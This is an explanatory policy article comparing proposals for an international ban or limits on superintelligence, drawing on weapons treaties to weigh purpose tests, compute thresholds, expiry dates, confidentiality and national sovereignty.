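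The heads of those companies want limits rather than a ban. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases. Both plans would let superintelligence go ahead in stages.

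Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, backed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control of AI. Earlier in the year, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded body to test leading models before release, with exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day.

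President Trump is the most powerful opponent. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, though he also said that people had to watch it carefully. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate and keep AI under human control, which is warmer language than Trump's but does not commit China to building less. Tang Jie, founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from giving many people access to AI rather than from technological barriers.

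### Limits borrowed from the weapons treaties

Governments that wanted a ban would have to set limits on how far it could extend. Weapons treaties and export lists offer several ways to do that, though none would be easy to apply to AI.

#### A purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its holder's purpose, so it covers new poisons without a new list. A similar AI clause might read: *Members may train AI systems only for peaceful purposes, and only with types and amounts of computation that fit those purposes.* The rule about amounts could be useful because a company that claims to be building a tool to read X-rays would struggle to explain a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

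The rule about purposes would work badly. A chemist who wants only to make ink does not gas a village by accident, but Scher and colleagues fear that AI developers with harmless aims could cause a disaster by accident. A company could truthfully say it wants to cure cancer and still build a dangerous general system to do it. Officials who decide which purposes are acceptable could also approve their own country's companies and refuse foreign ones.

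A narrower ban could cover only systems specifically designed to be superintelligent. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which bans using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently but does not ban other lasers. Engineers choose what a laser weapon does, whereas AI developers discover many of a system's abilities only after training it. The ban would therefore miss a system that turned out to be superintelligent without being designed to be.

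#### Minimum quantities

The chemical treaty exempts small users from routine declarations, and the AI draft similarly exempts clusters equivalent to sixteen or fewer H100 chips. To stop owners from avoiding declaration by splitting up a large cluster, the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work on a job together. It also sets a separate limit on their memory. Someone could still avoid declaring a large cluster by renting several rooms under different names, as long as nobody discovered that the same person was behind them.

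Chemical thresholds can stay fixed for decades because a tonne of thiodiglycol always makes the same amount of mustard gas, but sixteen chips can do more each year if methods improve. If the head of the draft's technical body used the thirty-day emergency power to reduce the permitted cluster size, a university with twelve chips could suddenly be in breach.

Generous minimums would answer part of Sacks's complaint by sparing small companies the paperwork. But those companies could still pose risks. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter.

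#### Public knowledge

Export lists usually exempt information that is already public. An AI treaty could include the clause *This treaty does not restrict information that its owner has released for anyone to use.* This exemption would do little harm under a cap on computation. But under a research ban, a developer could exempt any forbidden method by posting it online, and the clause would also protect published model weights.

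Negotiators could close that gap by exempting only what was public on the day the treaty took effect. Officials would then have to decide whether a new paper adds something or merely combines known ideas. The American government faced that question in the *Progressive* case.

#### A right to peaceful use

A right as vague as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would cause the same argument about chips that governments have had about enrichment. A precise one might read: *Every member may buy AI chips and run approved models on them, subject only to the inspections in this treaty.*

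The draft is less generous. It includes a wish to preserve access to AI's benefits, but the United States or China could veto any exception to the training limits. A guaranteed right would protect smaller countries better, but it would also make it easier for a government to collect chips lawfully, leave the treaty and immediately start a training run that the treaty had forbidden.

#### Changes only by the members

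Countries might accept a treaty more readily if widening it required the members' approval. A clause could read, *A change to any limit takes effect only when two-thirds of the members approve it.* Changes would be slow under this rule. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took twenty months to agree on listing the Novichok agents. If AI methods improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a given system would fall to about a sixth of its starting level in that time. A government with a large project under way could also delay a change by gathering enough votes against it.

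Miotti's treaty leaves unsettled who would control the limits, since the members would review them every year but the future agency would be responsible for adjusting them. One possible compromise is a limit that falls by a fixed share each year unless the members vote otherwise. Every government would then know when it signed how strict the treaty would become, though nobody can know the right rate in advance.

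#### Expiry dates

Limits that expire, like those in the 2015 agreement with Iran, can be waited out. An AI developer could collect chips and data throughout a ten-year treaty and use them when it ended. Scher and colleagues would tie the end of the ban to progress in alignment instead of a date. They grant that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough.

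Negotiators could put an expiry date on the upstream controls alone: *The ban on superintelligence is permanent. The rules on chips and research lapse after five years unless two-thirds of the members renew them.* Officials would have to show at each renewal that they still need the wider powers. Renewal can become automatic, though, and a few large countries could demand favours for their votes. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

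#### Confidentiality

The chemical industry accepted inspections partly because the treaty protects business secrets. A strict rule for AI would require inspectors to report only whether a training run complied and to destroy all other data within ninety days. Belfield describes a technique that might help, which shows an auditor whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. A developer could abuse the secrecy rule by calling evidence of a forbidden run a trade secret, and officials could use it to hide their own mistakes.

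The draft protects whistleblowers, cancels any employment contract that would silence them, and requires members to offer them asylum. Its confidentiality rules bar inspectors from taking data out of a training site and let them pass on only what matters for the agreement. But the technical body would still pass everything it learns to the United States and China, so a company in France would have no protection from the two governments most interested in its secrets.

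### Effectiveness against consent

Supporters of upstream controls argue that a narrow ban would fail because no one would discover a breach until the dangerous system existed. They want rules on chips and research so that inspectors can act before then.

Their opponents worry about who would hold such powers and how widely those powers would spread. Some critics of Hassabis's testing body feared that it would let Washington switch off everyone's AI, according to TechCentral. The concern in the Tribune's column is that two capitals would make the rules and the other 191 members of the United Nations would receive them already finished. Sacks makes a domestic version of the argument, that large companies will end up with fewer competitors.

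Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central chip sites, monitored training and lists of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without a ban, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps with help from a government. If the company managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold unchallengeable economic, military or technological power, perhaps permanently. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, licenses exports, inspects nuclear sites and restricts publication of nuclear research. They think that shared control between countries, narrow legal powers and openness could reduce the risk of abuse.

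The reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, since the choice is between a system that nobody controls and one that a handful of people control. It is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, or if many companies and countries would reach it at about the same time. In those cases governments would gain the new powers immediately, to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The American precedents show that governments can run such controls, but they are little evidence of how well governments use them. The draft also weakens two of the safeguards its authors recommend, because officials can redefine the forbidden research later and only two governments have a veto.

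Consent also affects whether a ban works. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A ban therefore needs nearly every country to join, and each extra control gives some government a reason to stay out or build its own chips. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks, with access to AI computing as an incentive and sanctions as a last resort.

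The weapons treaties suggest that countries object more to controls that others wrote than to broad controls. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted reports and inspections that cover thousands of ordinary factories, and each member has a vote on changes. The Australia Group's lists impose much less on importing countries, which still complain because they have no vote. American allies similarly protested against the AI Diffusion Rule.

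### What each country could still decide

The designs differ most in what they leave to national governments.

| Design | Members could still decide | Members could no longer decide | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 compute cap | Research, chipmaking, and stricter rules of their own | Whether to build, own or use systems above the limit | Not bound |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Whether to build advanced AI under safeguards | Which countries may buy large numbers of advanced chips | Little access to new chips |
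| 2025 draft agreement | Use of existing models, specialised research, small training runs | Large training runs, where large clusters go, much AI research | No access to AI chips; possible sanctions or action against their AI projects |
| 2026 Call and US-China channel | Everything | Nothing | Not bound |

Miotti's 2023 treaty includes an article protecting a country's freedom to ban systems well below the common limit, or to judge them by their abilities instead of their training. The treaty would therefore set a minimum level of caution, and a country that wanted looser rules for large systems would have to stay out.

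Under the 2025 draft, members could try to disrupt an AI project in a country that had not joined, if sanctions had failed to stop it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they broke none of its rules by building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want no such exception for superintelligence, because they think a single one anywhere would threaten everyone.

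Members of the agreement would have unequal rights. Germany, for example, could send a representative to the division that classifies research, and the Executive Council might invite it to join a debate. But it would have no vote on the Council unless the United States and China admitted it. It could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in either country, but the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the government under suspicion could block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own Executive Council vote to stop it.
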